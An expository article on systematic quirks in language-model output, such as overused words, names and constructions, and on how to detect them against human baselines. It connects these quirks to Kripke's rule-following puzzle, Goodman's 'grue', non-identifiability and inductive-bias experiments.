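# Stable nonstandard generalisations in language models and how to detect them

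## What counts as a stable nonstandard generalisation

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four language models for 20,000 short stories without naming a subject, and 51.2% of the stories contained the word "lighthouse". The models used the word about 3,000 times per million words, compared with about 5.5 times per million in contemporary English novels.

A language model is a program that learns to continue any passage of writing by training on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The people who wrote the text are the model's training population. A model mostly picks up their habits, but it sometimes settles on a word, meaning or rule that it uses consistently and they do not.

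A stable nonstandard generalisation, or deviation for short, is a habit of this sort that meets three conditions. It is systematic, meaning that a rule or some feature of the input predicts when it will appear. It is stable, meaning that it recurs when someone samples the model again or rewords the request. And it is nonstandard, meaning that the training population behaves differently in the same context. We call it a generalisation because a model has seen only finitely many examples and has to extend them to new requests. The lighthouse, for example, is part of how these models extend what they have read about stories.

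### How a language model learns and writes

A model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or pieces of words. From any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", in an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model might rate "be" as the likeliest continuation. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the network, a little at a time and over an enormous number of examples, so that the tokens which really came next get higher probabilities. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

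$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 1/100 adds 4.6. Held-out loss is the same average, computed on text from the same source as the training data that the developers did not train on. It is a good measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, but it detects deviations poorly because unusual behaviour on one rare type of request barely changes an average over billions of tokens.

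Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example exchanges, and then on responses that people have ranked, until it behaves like an assistant. The people who wrote the pretraining text therefore shape a chatbot's language, and so does the much smaller number who wrote or rated the post-training material.

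The software usually generates text by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating. This process, called sampling, is why the same request yields a different story each time. Training a model again takes far more compute than sampling again, and it may start from a different random seed, the number that fixes a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. A habit that appears with one seed and not with another is still a deviation of the model that has it, but seeds matter for explaining why the habit arose.

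### The conditions applied

Character names are a good test of what "systematic" requires. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and measured how often two characters randomly picked from the same batch shared a first name. Without countermeasures, the average was 7.3%. Names such as Elara and Elias recur across models, languages and prompts, though each model has its own profile. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering, left the profiles unchanged.

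When the researchers then banned the names the models were known to use most, the models repeatedly used a few new ones. The rule "This model picks names from a very small pool" predicts this result, while "This model often uses the name Elara" is too narrow to predict it. Whether a habit looks systematic can therefore depend on how the rule is worded.

Hamilton and Mimno give stronger evidence that the habit is stable under resampling than under rewording. They drew 1,000 stories from each model for each of five prompts, which is plenty, but the prompts were nearly identical, ranging from "Write a story" to "Please tell a story". They mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but base their counts on the simple ones. A rewording test should keep the meaning of the request and change as much else as possible. If a user asks for a story set in a desert and it contains no lighthouse,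 that isn't evidence against a habit of writing about lighthouses, because the meaning of the request has changed.

A related experiment in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) rewrote the models' answers instead of changing the prompts. Classifiers could still tell which model had produced a text after it was translated into Chinese. They also did better than chance on summaries of the texts, though with much lower accuracy. This is evidence that some habits go beyond word choice, but it doesn't show that they persist when the prompt changes.

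People most often skip the condition "in the same context". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in 5,285 answers from five commercial models and found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense as in a collection of human writing. But the human writers, who included exam candidates and members of online communities, were answering different prompts, so the models may have faced more questions that called for a correction. The researchers therefore also judged individual uses by whether the context gave a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything. Of 307 model uses, 1.3% were defective and 52.8% were correct but unneeded. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were unneeded. This comparison is much fairer, although the human sample is small and a language model assigned the labels before an audit.

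### What a deviation is not

A random error is not a stable generalisation. If a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" once in two hundred tries and uses "are" in all the others, the error came from sampling, and the model's rule for agreement is fine. If it instead writes "is" whenever a singular noun comes just before the verb, it is following a different rule (agree with the nearest noun), which gives the right answer in many sentences. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is its underlying capacity. Millière and Buckner point out that inferring competence from performance can go wrong in both directions, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons or fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity in question.

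An error caused by a missing fact is harder to distinguish from a stable nonstandard generalisation, because it can be perfectly repeatable. If a model's training text ends in March and a mayor loses office in May, the model will name the former mayor every time, however the question is worded. But its answer changes when the prompt includes the election result. A person who had read only the same text would have made the same mistake.

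Minority dialects are also systematic and stable, so "nonstandard" cannot have its style-guide meaning here. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists "You like that, isn't it?" as regular Nigerian English. Speakers of African-American English use a habitual "be", as in "she be working" for something she usually does. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences from a corpus of that dialect and found that its grammatical features had similar frequencies in each. A model that uses such forms where those speakers would is following the usage of a real population, and it is fair to compare it with that population.

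When a user asks for a particular style, the request explains the result except where the model overshoots. Someone who requests a poem about a lighthouse and gets one has learned nothing about the model's habits. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes a trial in which ChatGPT-4, told to recast an academic abstract in Nigerian English, exaggerated the dialect's features and relied heavily on Nigerian Pidgin. The exaggeration might be a deviation from how Nigerian academics write, but one abstract is not enough to show that it is stable.

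### Whose usage counts as standard

*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) describes meaning, in one of its two senses, as normative behaviour observed in a given community. A generalisation is likewise nonstandard only relative to a community. In practice, each test compares the model with a particular record of human usage, called the baseline usage, and there are four obvious candidates for it.

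The most literal standard of comparison is the pretraining corpus. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the one for OLMo 3, an open model family. The name "Elara" occurs in it 0.7 times per million words. However, a whole corpus mixes every genre. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues, without a count, that "not X but Y" is common in advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages, which make up a substantial part of web text. A model that used the phrase in condolence letters at the average web rate would match its corpus, but the letters would still be strange.

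The part of the corpus in the same genre is usually a better baseline. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to pick out fiction from OLMo 3's pretraining text, where "Elara" appears 1.2 times per million. In the stories from their four models, the rate is 1,221 per million. About a quarter of what the classifier labelled fiction in a test was something else, but such errors could not plausibly explain a thousandfold difference.

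A third possible comparison is with the people who wrote or rated the post-training data, and it makes the same name look less unusual. "Elara" appears at a rate of 108 per million in the fiction within OLMo 3's post-training data, which reduces the excess to about elevenfold. However, it is doubtful how well this data represents people, because most of those stories derive from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, and a model presumably wrote much of the prose.

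For raters, the relevant evidence is what they prefer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) showed pairs of scientific abstracts to 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. One abstract in each pair contained more words typical of chatbots, and participants chose it 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward conclude that whether the overuse is a failure depends on whose preferences a model ought to reflect. That is fair, but a slight preference for a word in someone else's text is weak evidence of how often raters would write it themselves.

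Finally, the usage of present-day speakers matters if the question is what a reader will find odd today. That usage is changing, partly because of the models. In a large corpus of online news, Ugwuanyi found "delve into" at 1.47 to 1.69 occurrences per million words between 2018 and 2022, then at 4.68 in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. Rates also differ by country, with Malaysia, Hong Kong and India among the highest. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed by a language model, and a similar drift towards the models' vocabulary in unscripted podcasts. A baseline collected now therefore partly reflects the output of earlier models, and will make a deviation look smaller than it is.

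The word "boasts" shows how much the choice can matter. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, write 9,953 scientific abstracts, in which "boasts" occurred 5.37 times per million words. They also counted the word in several bodies of text, including PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

| Text for comparison | "boasts" per million words | ChatGPT-3.5's rate relative to it |
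|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, all years | 0.16 | about 34 times as high |
| PubMed abstracts, 2024 | 1.15 | nearly 5 times as high |
| Wikipedia articles and discussions | 1.48 | nearly 4 times as high |
| Mostly news texts and transcripts | 14.11 | less than half |

The model uses the word far more often than PubMed abstracts have on average over the long run, but less often than journalism, which a pretraining corpus also contains. Most of the excess disappears in a comparison with abstracts from 2024, because scientists, or the chatbots they wrote with, had taken up the word by then. There is no figure for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, because almost nothing about them is public. The model's rate is based on only about ten occurrences, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but chance alone would not explain the differences from PubMed's long-run average or from the news.

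Since the definition is based on what the training population does in the same context, the default baseline should be human text of the same genre from before chatbots were common, ideally from the model's own pretraining corpus. The other baselines are useful for other questions. A claim of deviation is hard to assess without a stated baseline.

### Four kinds of deviation

Many of the known cases concern how often a model uses a particular image or phrasing, such as the lighthouse, the "not X, but Y" construction, or the goblins that OpenAI's models kept mentioning. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most over-represented words for 98.5% of them. Nothing is wrong with any single story in which a lamp flickers, so a reader can see the deviation only by counting across many answers.

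A word can also have a different meaning for a model than for people. The relevant meaning here is the word's operational semantics, or how including it in a prompt changes the output. A machine-only synonym is a word that affects a model the same way another word does, though people see no such link between them. For example, "lack" has acted on a model much like a request for a short answer. Counting the words in a model's output would not reveal this, since the model may well use "lack" in its own prose just as people do.

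A model can also define a concept in the standard way but apply it to nonstandard cases. For example, it might give the dictionary definition of "vehicle" and agree with people about cars and lorries, but also count escalators. This kind of difference can be hard to separate from a difference in how often a model uses a phrase. Peng and colleagues found that 24.1% of the models' uses of the Mandarin construction rejected an idea that nothing in the context had raised, compared with 12.1% of the human uses. Part of the models' apparent preference for the construction may therefore come from a broader concept of when there is something to correct.

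The remaining kind concerns how a rule extends beyond familiar cases. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models on addition and found that they were nearly perfect on sums of the length they had trained on but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Testing on held-out sums of the familiar length would not have revealed this, because many rules give the same answers there. The classic invented example is Saul Kripke's "quus", which matches "plus" only for small numbers. Barman and colleagues take from Kripke the view that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which continuation is right, so the training population matters even for arithmetic. A collapse in accuracy alone does not count as a deviation, because a model that produces arbitrary digits on long sums follows no rule there. A model that always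 drops the carry after the tenth digit would be following one.

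## Why finite text leaves several generalisations open

A rule that drops every carry after the tenth digit agrees with ordinary addition on any two numbers of up to nine digits. For a model trained only on such sums, it is a rival rule: it fits the same training data as the standard rule but gives different answers elsewhere. Data that fit several rules in this way underdetermine the rule, and reading the data more carefully won't narrow the options to one. Philosophers debated underdetermination long before language models existed, and one of their best-known examples, quus, is also about addition.

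### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke, an American philosopher, introduced quus in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as part of a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reconstructs his argument in detail. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because everyone has done only finitely many sums.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

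$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

She can't refute the sceptic by citing her past sums, because quus gives the same answer as plus for every one of them. She once added 12 and 10 and got 22, for example, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but he argues that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic lets her cite any fact and grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought. The challenge is therefore about whether she meant anything definite, not about how she can be sure what she meant.

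She might answer that she learned a procedure. To add 68 and 57, she counts out heaps of 68 and 57 marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for every heap she has met but a different result for larger ones. Any instruction she cites will contain words that she has used only finitely many times. The same problem arises for a language model whose training text includes a textbook statement of the rule for addition, since the statement is more text that the model could extend in different ways.

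Her more promising reply is to appeal to dispositions. A disposition is what something would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, would shatter if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. She has given only a few answers, but all along she would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57. This reply looks even stronger for a language model, because the weights fix the probability of every continuation of every prompt the model can take in, and anyone with access can type in 68 + 57 and see what it outputs.

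Kripke's sceptic replies that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* uses the name "skaddition" for a function that gives the sum whenever the numbers are small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Everything she would ever say fits both addition and skaddition. A language model has a similar limit, because it can process only so many tokens at once.

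The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that an ordinary glass also has dispositions concerning situations it could never be in. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass. But a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, so we could learn nothing about the woman from that creature's answers.

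Dispositions also include bad habits. Smith regularly forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If he means by "plus" whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. The philosopher Jared Warren tries to avoid this by counting only what people reliably answer in normal conditions, when they are sober and rested. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, someone who meant quus and regularly got it wrong by giving sums would also pass that test. The only way to exclude him is to stipulate that the person being tested means addition, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

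A more general difficulty is that a disposition is a fact about what someone would say, while meaning is supposed to determine what they should say. Running a language model shows what it outputs for 68 + 57, but whether that output is right depends on a standard that the run doesn't supply.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a related puzzle. A thing is grue if it is green before some chosen time, say the start of 2100, and blue from then on. All the emeralds anyone has examined have been green. Those observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second predicts that emeralds will be blue from the start of 2100.

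Goodman asks which predicates to project, that is, to extend from observed cases to unobserved ones. He assumes that we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks what entitles us to expect unobserved emeralds to be green. Kripke assumes that 68 + 57 is 125 and asks what makes "plus" mean addition. He drew analogies with Goodman, as *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes, but he also said that the scepticism he found in Wittgenstein was a new form. Both puzzles arise for a speaker who will apply "green" to green things until 2100 and to blue things afterwards, since it is natural to say that such a speaker means grue.

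Both puzzles arise for language models. A rule such as "write 'colour' in British documents dated before 2100 and 'color' in later ones" fits British usage so far, and whether a model will follow it in a letter dated 2101 is a question about projection. Even after we know what the model does, we can still ask what its words mean.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a model has to learn which things are vehicles, and its training text settles the answer for all but 20 objects. A complete rule classifies each of those 20 as a vehicle or not, so $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rules fit the text equally well. If the text settled one more object, 524,288 rules would remain. The text would have to settle all 20 to leave a single rule, and in a language the number of unseen cases is practically unlimited.

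On average, these rules agree with the standard rule on 10 of the 20 objects, and only 211 of them agree on 18 or more. A learner that picked at random among the rules that fit would therefore do that well about once in 5,000 tries. So a learner that consistently handles unseen cases correctly must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The count shows how much the data leave open, but it doesn't indicate which of the million rules a particular model is likely to adopt.

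### Two models with the same loss

Language models produce probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so for them the problem is statistical. A class of statistical models is identifiable if unlimited data would single out one best model. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are not identifiable, and that two of them can have equal held-out loss and still behave very differently.

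Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities $q$ are from those of the source of the text, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts $x$, with each term multiplied by $p(x)$, the text's probability in the source, so a text that never occurs in the source adds nothing. A model's expected loss on a whole text equals this divergence plus an amount that depends only on the source, so two models with the same divergence have the same expected loss. A model also assigns probabilities to the continuations of openings that never occur in the source, but these probabilities don't affect the loss.

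Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a miniature language whose only sentences are "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. Two rules together describe it: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on this language, then gave it openings such as "abaa" that already break the second rule. The training data don't determine whether the model should still produce equal numbers of a's and b's. Averaged over 20 random seeds, it did so in 43.7% of cases, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger's team also trained two other models with an extra training signal about such openings, which was helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

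In real text, few openings have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues therefore define a looser notion, calling a property of the source "ε-non-identifiable" if some model within a small divergence ε of the source lacks it. They prove that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can be ε-non-identifiable. Their proof starts from an idealised source that has this ability and changes its top predictions after a few long prompts so that the wrong answer becomes the most likely. Because any particular long prompt is very improbable, the divergence can be as small as one likes.

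The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a model matches the source exactly, except after certain openings that have a total probability $e$. Texts that avoid those openings contribute nothing to the divergence, because the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In the remaining texts the opening has the same probability under both and cancels, which leaves only the difference between the continuations. If that difference averages $D$, then

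$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = e \times D$$

Let $D$ be 20 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is a drastic difference. If the source always continued such an opening in one way, the model would give that continuation a probability of about two in a billion. Here is how the difference would show up in a test on held-out text, for openings of various degrees of rarity:

| Total probability of the openings | Overall divergence, in nats | Expected cases in a million held-out sequences |
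|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.00002 | 1 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.00000002 | 0.001 |

If openings are as rare as those in the last row, a tester would need a thousand such test sets to expect a single case. But a tester who suspected the right opening could type it in and see the difference at once. Openings that are rare in the source may also not be rare in use, because people ask chatbots for things that few documents contain. Inputs of a kind that is absent or extremely rare in the training data are called out-of-distribution cases, and rival rules can differ on them with almost no effect on the loss.

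Underdetermination doesn't explain every deviation. It is clear from human fiction that few stories contain lighthouses, and a model that put them in half of all the fiction it continued would have a higher held-out loss. Text in which the bare request "Write a story" is followed immediately by a story is much rarer. Underdetermination may partly explain what a model writes after that request, but we can't conclude that from the argument alone.

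### Attempts to close the gap

Kripke's own solution relies on agreement with other people instead of a fact about the individual. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours in enough cases. When a customer hands over a slip marked "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, each has grounds to say that the other means five by "five". A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right, and the word "right" would have no use.

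But communities are also finite. Blackburn pointed out that the combined dispositions of a whole society fit skaddition just as one person's do. Wright (1984) likewise held that a community is no better off than a solitary speaker when it comes to objective meaning, though he allowed that it might support a thinner notion of correctness. These objections are serious for explaining what makes it true that "plus" means addition for numbers of any length. They matter much less to someone testing a chatbot, because in nearly all the cases a tester will try, people have a settled practice or can say what they would do, and that provides a standard.

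But having a standard doesn't make a model follow it. Barman and colleagues add that people keep correcting one another, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. Post-training narrows this difference somewhat because raters correct the model, but they see only finitely many of its answers.

David Lewis, an American metaphysician, argued in 1983 that the world helps to determine what words mean, because some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that have them really are alike. On his view, if several meanings fit the way people use a word, the word has the most natural of them. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two different procedures with an "or". Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness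 could apply both to physical properties such as green and to mathematical functions. Lewis's idea is also not enough to predict what a model learns. Even if addition is objectively the more natural function, training won't necessarily find it. That would require an inductive bias in favour of natural properties, and only experiments could show that a network has one.

Preferring plus to quus because it has a shorter definition has a similar weakness, since the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2100 and green from then on. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards", and would find it needlessly complicated. Nobody knows in advance which rules are simple to encode in a network's weights. A rule that handles only a fixed number of digits might well be simpler to encode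 than one that works for any length.

Kripke and Wright object to simplicity for a different reason. A speaker knows straight away that 125 fits what she means by "plus", without looking for the simplest account of her past sums. This is a fair point about self-knowledge, but it hardly matters for language models, because a tester has to infer a model's rule from its behaviour. It makes sense to try the simplest candidate first, as long as the tester then looks for cases that would refute it.

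The remaining reply comes from the mathematical theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner sees more and more data and may revise its hypothesis along the way. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Some general claims can be learned in this sense with at most one revision. For example, a learner can start by assuming that every number in an endless list is positive, and switch to "false" if a counterexample turns up. Similarly, a single sum involving a number of 57 or more refutes quus.

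Barman and colleagues object that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the list grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. Their objection is sound, but a simpler one doesn't depend on scepticism about meaning. A learner gets no signal when it has settled on the right hypothesis, and training always stops after finitely many examples. At that point, some version of quus with a high enough threshold still fits everything the learner has seen.

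They also cite a proof that certain general claims cannot be learned with one revision if the learner assigns about equal probability to different continuations beyond its data. This is a strong condition, and the transformer trained on a's and b's did not meet it. It evened up the number of a's and b's far more often than an untrained network did, although nothing in its data required this.

### Barman and colleagues' argument about language models

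Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. They write that these models put into practice the view that a word's meaning is its use, because the models learn only from patterns of use in text. The training data correspond to the woman's past sums. Since finite use doesn't determine a unique rule, success on held-out text doesn't show that a model has acquired the rule. Success on an out-of-distribution test doesn't show it either, because that test is also a finite set of cases.

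The argument so far is convincing, but testing is still useful because it can exclude particular rival rules, though not all of them. If a model correctly adds a few hundred pairs of 30-digit numbers, then it doesn't follow quus with a threshold of 57, and it doesn't drop carries after the tenth digit. A tester can say which rivals a set of cases has ruled out and which remain.

The weakest step in Barman and colleagues' argument is their conclusion that we should not expect models to have learned to follow rules from finite use. They take the collapse of accuracy on long sums to be what the puzzle about plus and quus would lead us to expect. But the puzzle implies nothing about what a learner will do. If finite experience were enough reason to expect failure, we should expect people to fail too. Kripke's woman has also done only finitely many sums, yet she answers 125, as does almost everybody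 else who has learned to add. Kripke never suggests otherwise. He asks what makes their answer right.

How a learner handles an unseen case depends on its inductive bias, and a learner could pick the standard rule every time even when the data underdetermine it. The collapse in the experiments is evidence about the models tested, but the philosophical argument would have been just as sound if every model had added perfectly. The collapse also doesn't look much like quus, which would give the answer 5 for every long sum. Barman and colleagues report that a better scheme for marking the positions of digits extended the range of correct answers, and they credit the improvement to inductive bias, which comes close to conceding that underdetermination doesn't explain the collapse by itself.

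Their proposed remedy has a related difficulty. They hold that learners need two capacities to get beyond finite data: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure to its own output as often as necessary. These may well be what current models lack. Kripke's sceptic, though, would challenge them just as he challenged counting. A learner has applied any recursive procedure only finitely many times, so its past behaviour also fits a procedure that changes after the millionth step. Abstraction and recursion could explain how a learner comes to extend addition correctly, but they don't remove the underdetermination. The paper closes by defending them on the pragmatic ground that learners don't generalise well without them.

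### A mistake or a different meaning

Suppose testers find a model that drops every carry after the tenth digit. Its "plus" might stand for addition, which it computes badly, or for some other function, which it computes perfectly. The same question comes up about people. The Internet Encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical speaker who answers 10 for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6 and 12 for 6 + 7. If what speakers mean is determined by how they are disposed to answer, we can't call these answers mistakes.

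Externalists can call nonstandard generalisations mistakes. They hold that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head, in particular on how the speaker's community has used it. Mandelkern and Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In their example, a man called Luke knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except one sentence he has read, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it, he still says something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that a model's words may refer to what ours refer to. On this view, a model that applies a word in a nonstandard way is wrong about the thing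 the word refers to, much as Luke is wrong about Peano.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't single out what it refers to. The history of "water" involves H2O, which explains why the word doesn't refer to some other clear liquid found only on a distant planet. But wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, so the history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't settle the reference either, because they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Ostertag also notes that Kripke's account of names requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and whether a language model can intend anything is an open question.

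Ostertag's objection closely resembles the problem about quus, because a word's history is also a finite record of use. Every past sum of numbers below 57 was also their quum, and with a larger threshold the same would be true of every sum in the history of the word "plus". An externalist therefore needs something besides the history, such as the naturalness that Lewis appealed to, to determine that "plus" means addition.

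The argument's scope is also a problem. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of it for names and words like "water", but point out that most words are different. "Democracy" doesn't trace back to an object that someone once named, and "here" depends on the speaker's location, which is unclear for a language model. They also object that "community" is too vague a notion for the argument to rely on so heavily. Like "democracy", "plus" is a hard case because nobody could have pointed to a function when the word came into use.

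Baggio and Murphy nonetheless see why we might want a model's words to refer. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we couldn't say that the biography got anything wrong. In practice, people check whether what chatbots write is true, and when they do, they treat the words as having their ordinary meanings.

Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights can end up applying a word differently, although the word has the same history in both cases. Søgaard leaves open whether externalists have to account for this. They can answer that both models refer to the same thing and at least one is wrong about it, as can happen with two pupils of the same teacher. Søgaard prefers a mixed view, on which a model's internal representations fix the meaning of some words, such as those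 for colours, and chains of communication fix the meaning of others, such as names. On this view, a model with a grue-like use of "green" might really mean something different by it, while a model that credits Peano with Gödel's theorem would simply be mistaken.

Kripke's account of how people judge one another offers a rougher test that fits the arithmetic cases better. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, especially for easy sums, and if their wrong answers still seem to come from our procedure. By that test, the model that loses its carries after the tenth digit means addition and makes a systematic mistake, because everything else it does is column addition. It would be much harder to say this of a model that answered 5 to every sum above some threshold. Many cases will fall between these two, and there may be no definite answer as to whether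 the model is making a mistake or means something different, even when testers know exactly what it will output.

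## What decides which generalisation a model learns

If someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", a learner who goes by shape will take the word to mean "triangle", and a learner who goes by colour will take it to mean "blue thing". *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) uses this example to introduce inductive bias. A network's inductive bias comes from its design, the way it trains and chance. The make-up of the data can also affect which of two rules the network learns, even when no single example decides between them. Researchers have measured all of these influences, though mostly in small networks.

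### A preference for short rules

The simplest mathematical description of an inductive bias favours rules that can be stated briefly. Let $K$ be the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that carries out a rule. Before seeing any data, the learner gives the rule a weight of $2^{-K}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. If rule B takes 10 more bits to state than rule A, its starting weight is 1/1,024 of rule A's. Ten bits is barely more than one character of ordinary computer text, so adding a clause like "but drop the carries after the tenth digit" makes a rule's starting weight far lower.

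Data change these odds only if one rule predicts them better than the other:

$$\frac{P(B\mid \text{data})}{P(A\mid \text{data})}=\frac{1}{1024}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid B)}{P(\text{data}\mid A)}$$

When the two rules predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,024 after a trillion words. Ten sentences that are each twice as likely under B would make the odds even. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ideal learner's response to a prompt unlike anything in its training depends on the starting weights, however much data it has seen.

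Real networks don't follow this prior exactly. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every rule, so no training procedure can use it. $K$ also depends on the programming language, and switching languages can easily change it by more than 10 bits. The ideal learner also takes a weighted average of the predictions of every rule that fits, whereas training produces a single network.

Some evidence suggests a rough tendency in the same direction. Mészáros and colleagues watched a transformer learn the miniature language of "ab", "aabb" and so on. The model first raised the probability of any string with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this to strings with equal numbers of each. They argue, informally, that the rule about order is simpler. Researchers usually find out by experiment which rule a network learns.

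### Training on data that fit two rules

The standard experiment starts with two rules and a training set on which they always give the same answers. The experimenter trains a network until it does well on new examples of the same kind, then tests it on cases where the rules disagree. No training example favoured either rule, so the network's answers show which one it tends to follow.

McCoy and colleagues used this design to study how networks form English questions. They trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time, on simple sentences generated from a vocabulary of 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. To turn "Your zebra does read" into a question, for example, the network had to move "does" to the front.

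Two rules fit all the questions in the training set. One moves the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "does") to the front of the sentence, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-verb rule, which is correct in English, gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" McCoy's team scored only the first word of each answer, because the networks often garbled the rest.

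The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an innate bias towards grammatical structure, because all children learn the main-verb rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would distinguish between these rules.

Which rule the networks learned depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. One was the choice between the GRU and the LSTM, two kinds of recurrent network that engineers often treat as interchangeable. With the same type of attention, which lets a network look back over the input as it produces output, the median GRU followed the main-verb rule in 78% of test cases and the median LSTM in 5%. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's values can grow, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so perhaps to keep track of which auxiliary came first. McCoy and colleagues found that bounding the LSTM's values raised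 its figure to 43%, and that removing the bounds from the GRU lowered its figure to 54%.

A GRU trained on data consistent with only one of the rules learned to produce the right first word every time, whichever rule that was. A network that learns the first-auxiliary rule from ambiguous data may therefore be capable of learning the other one.

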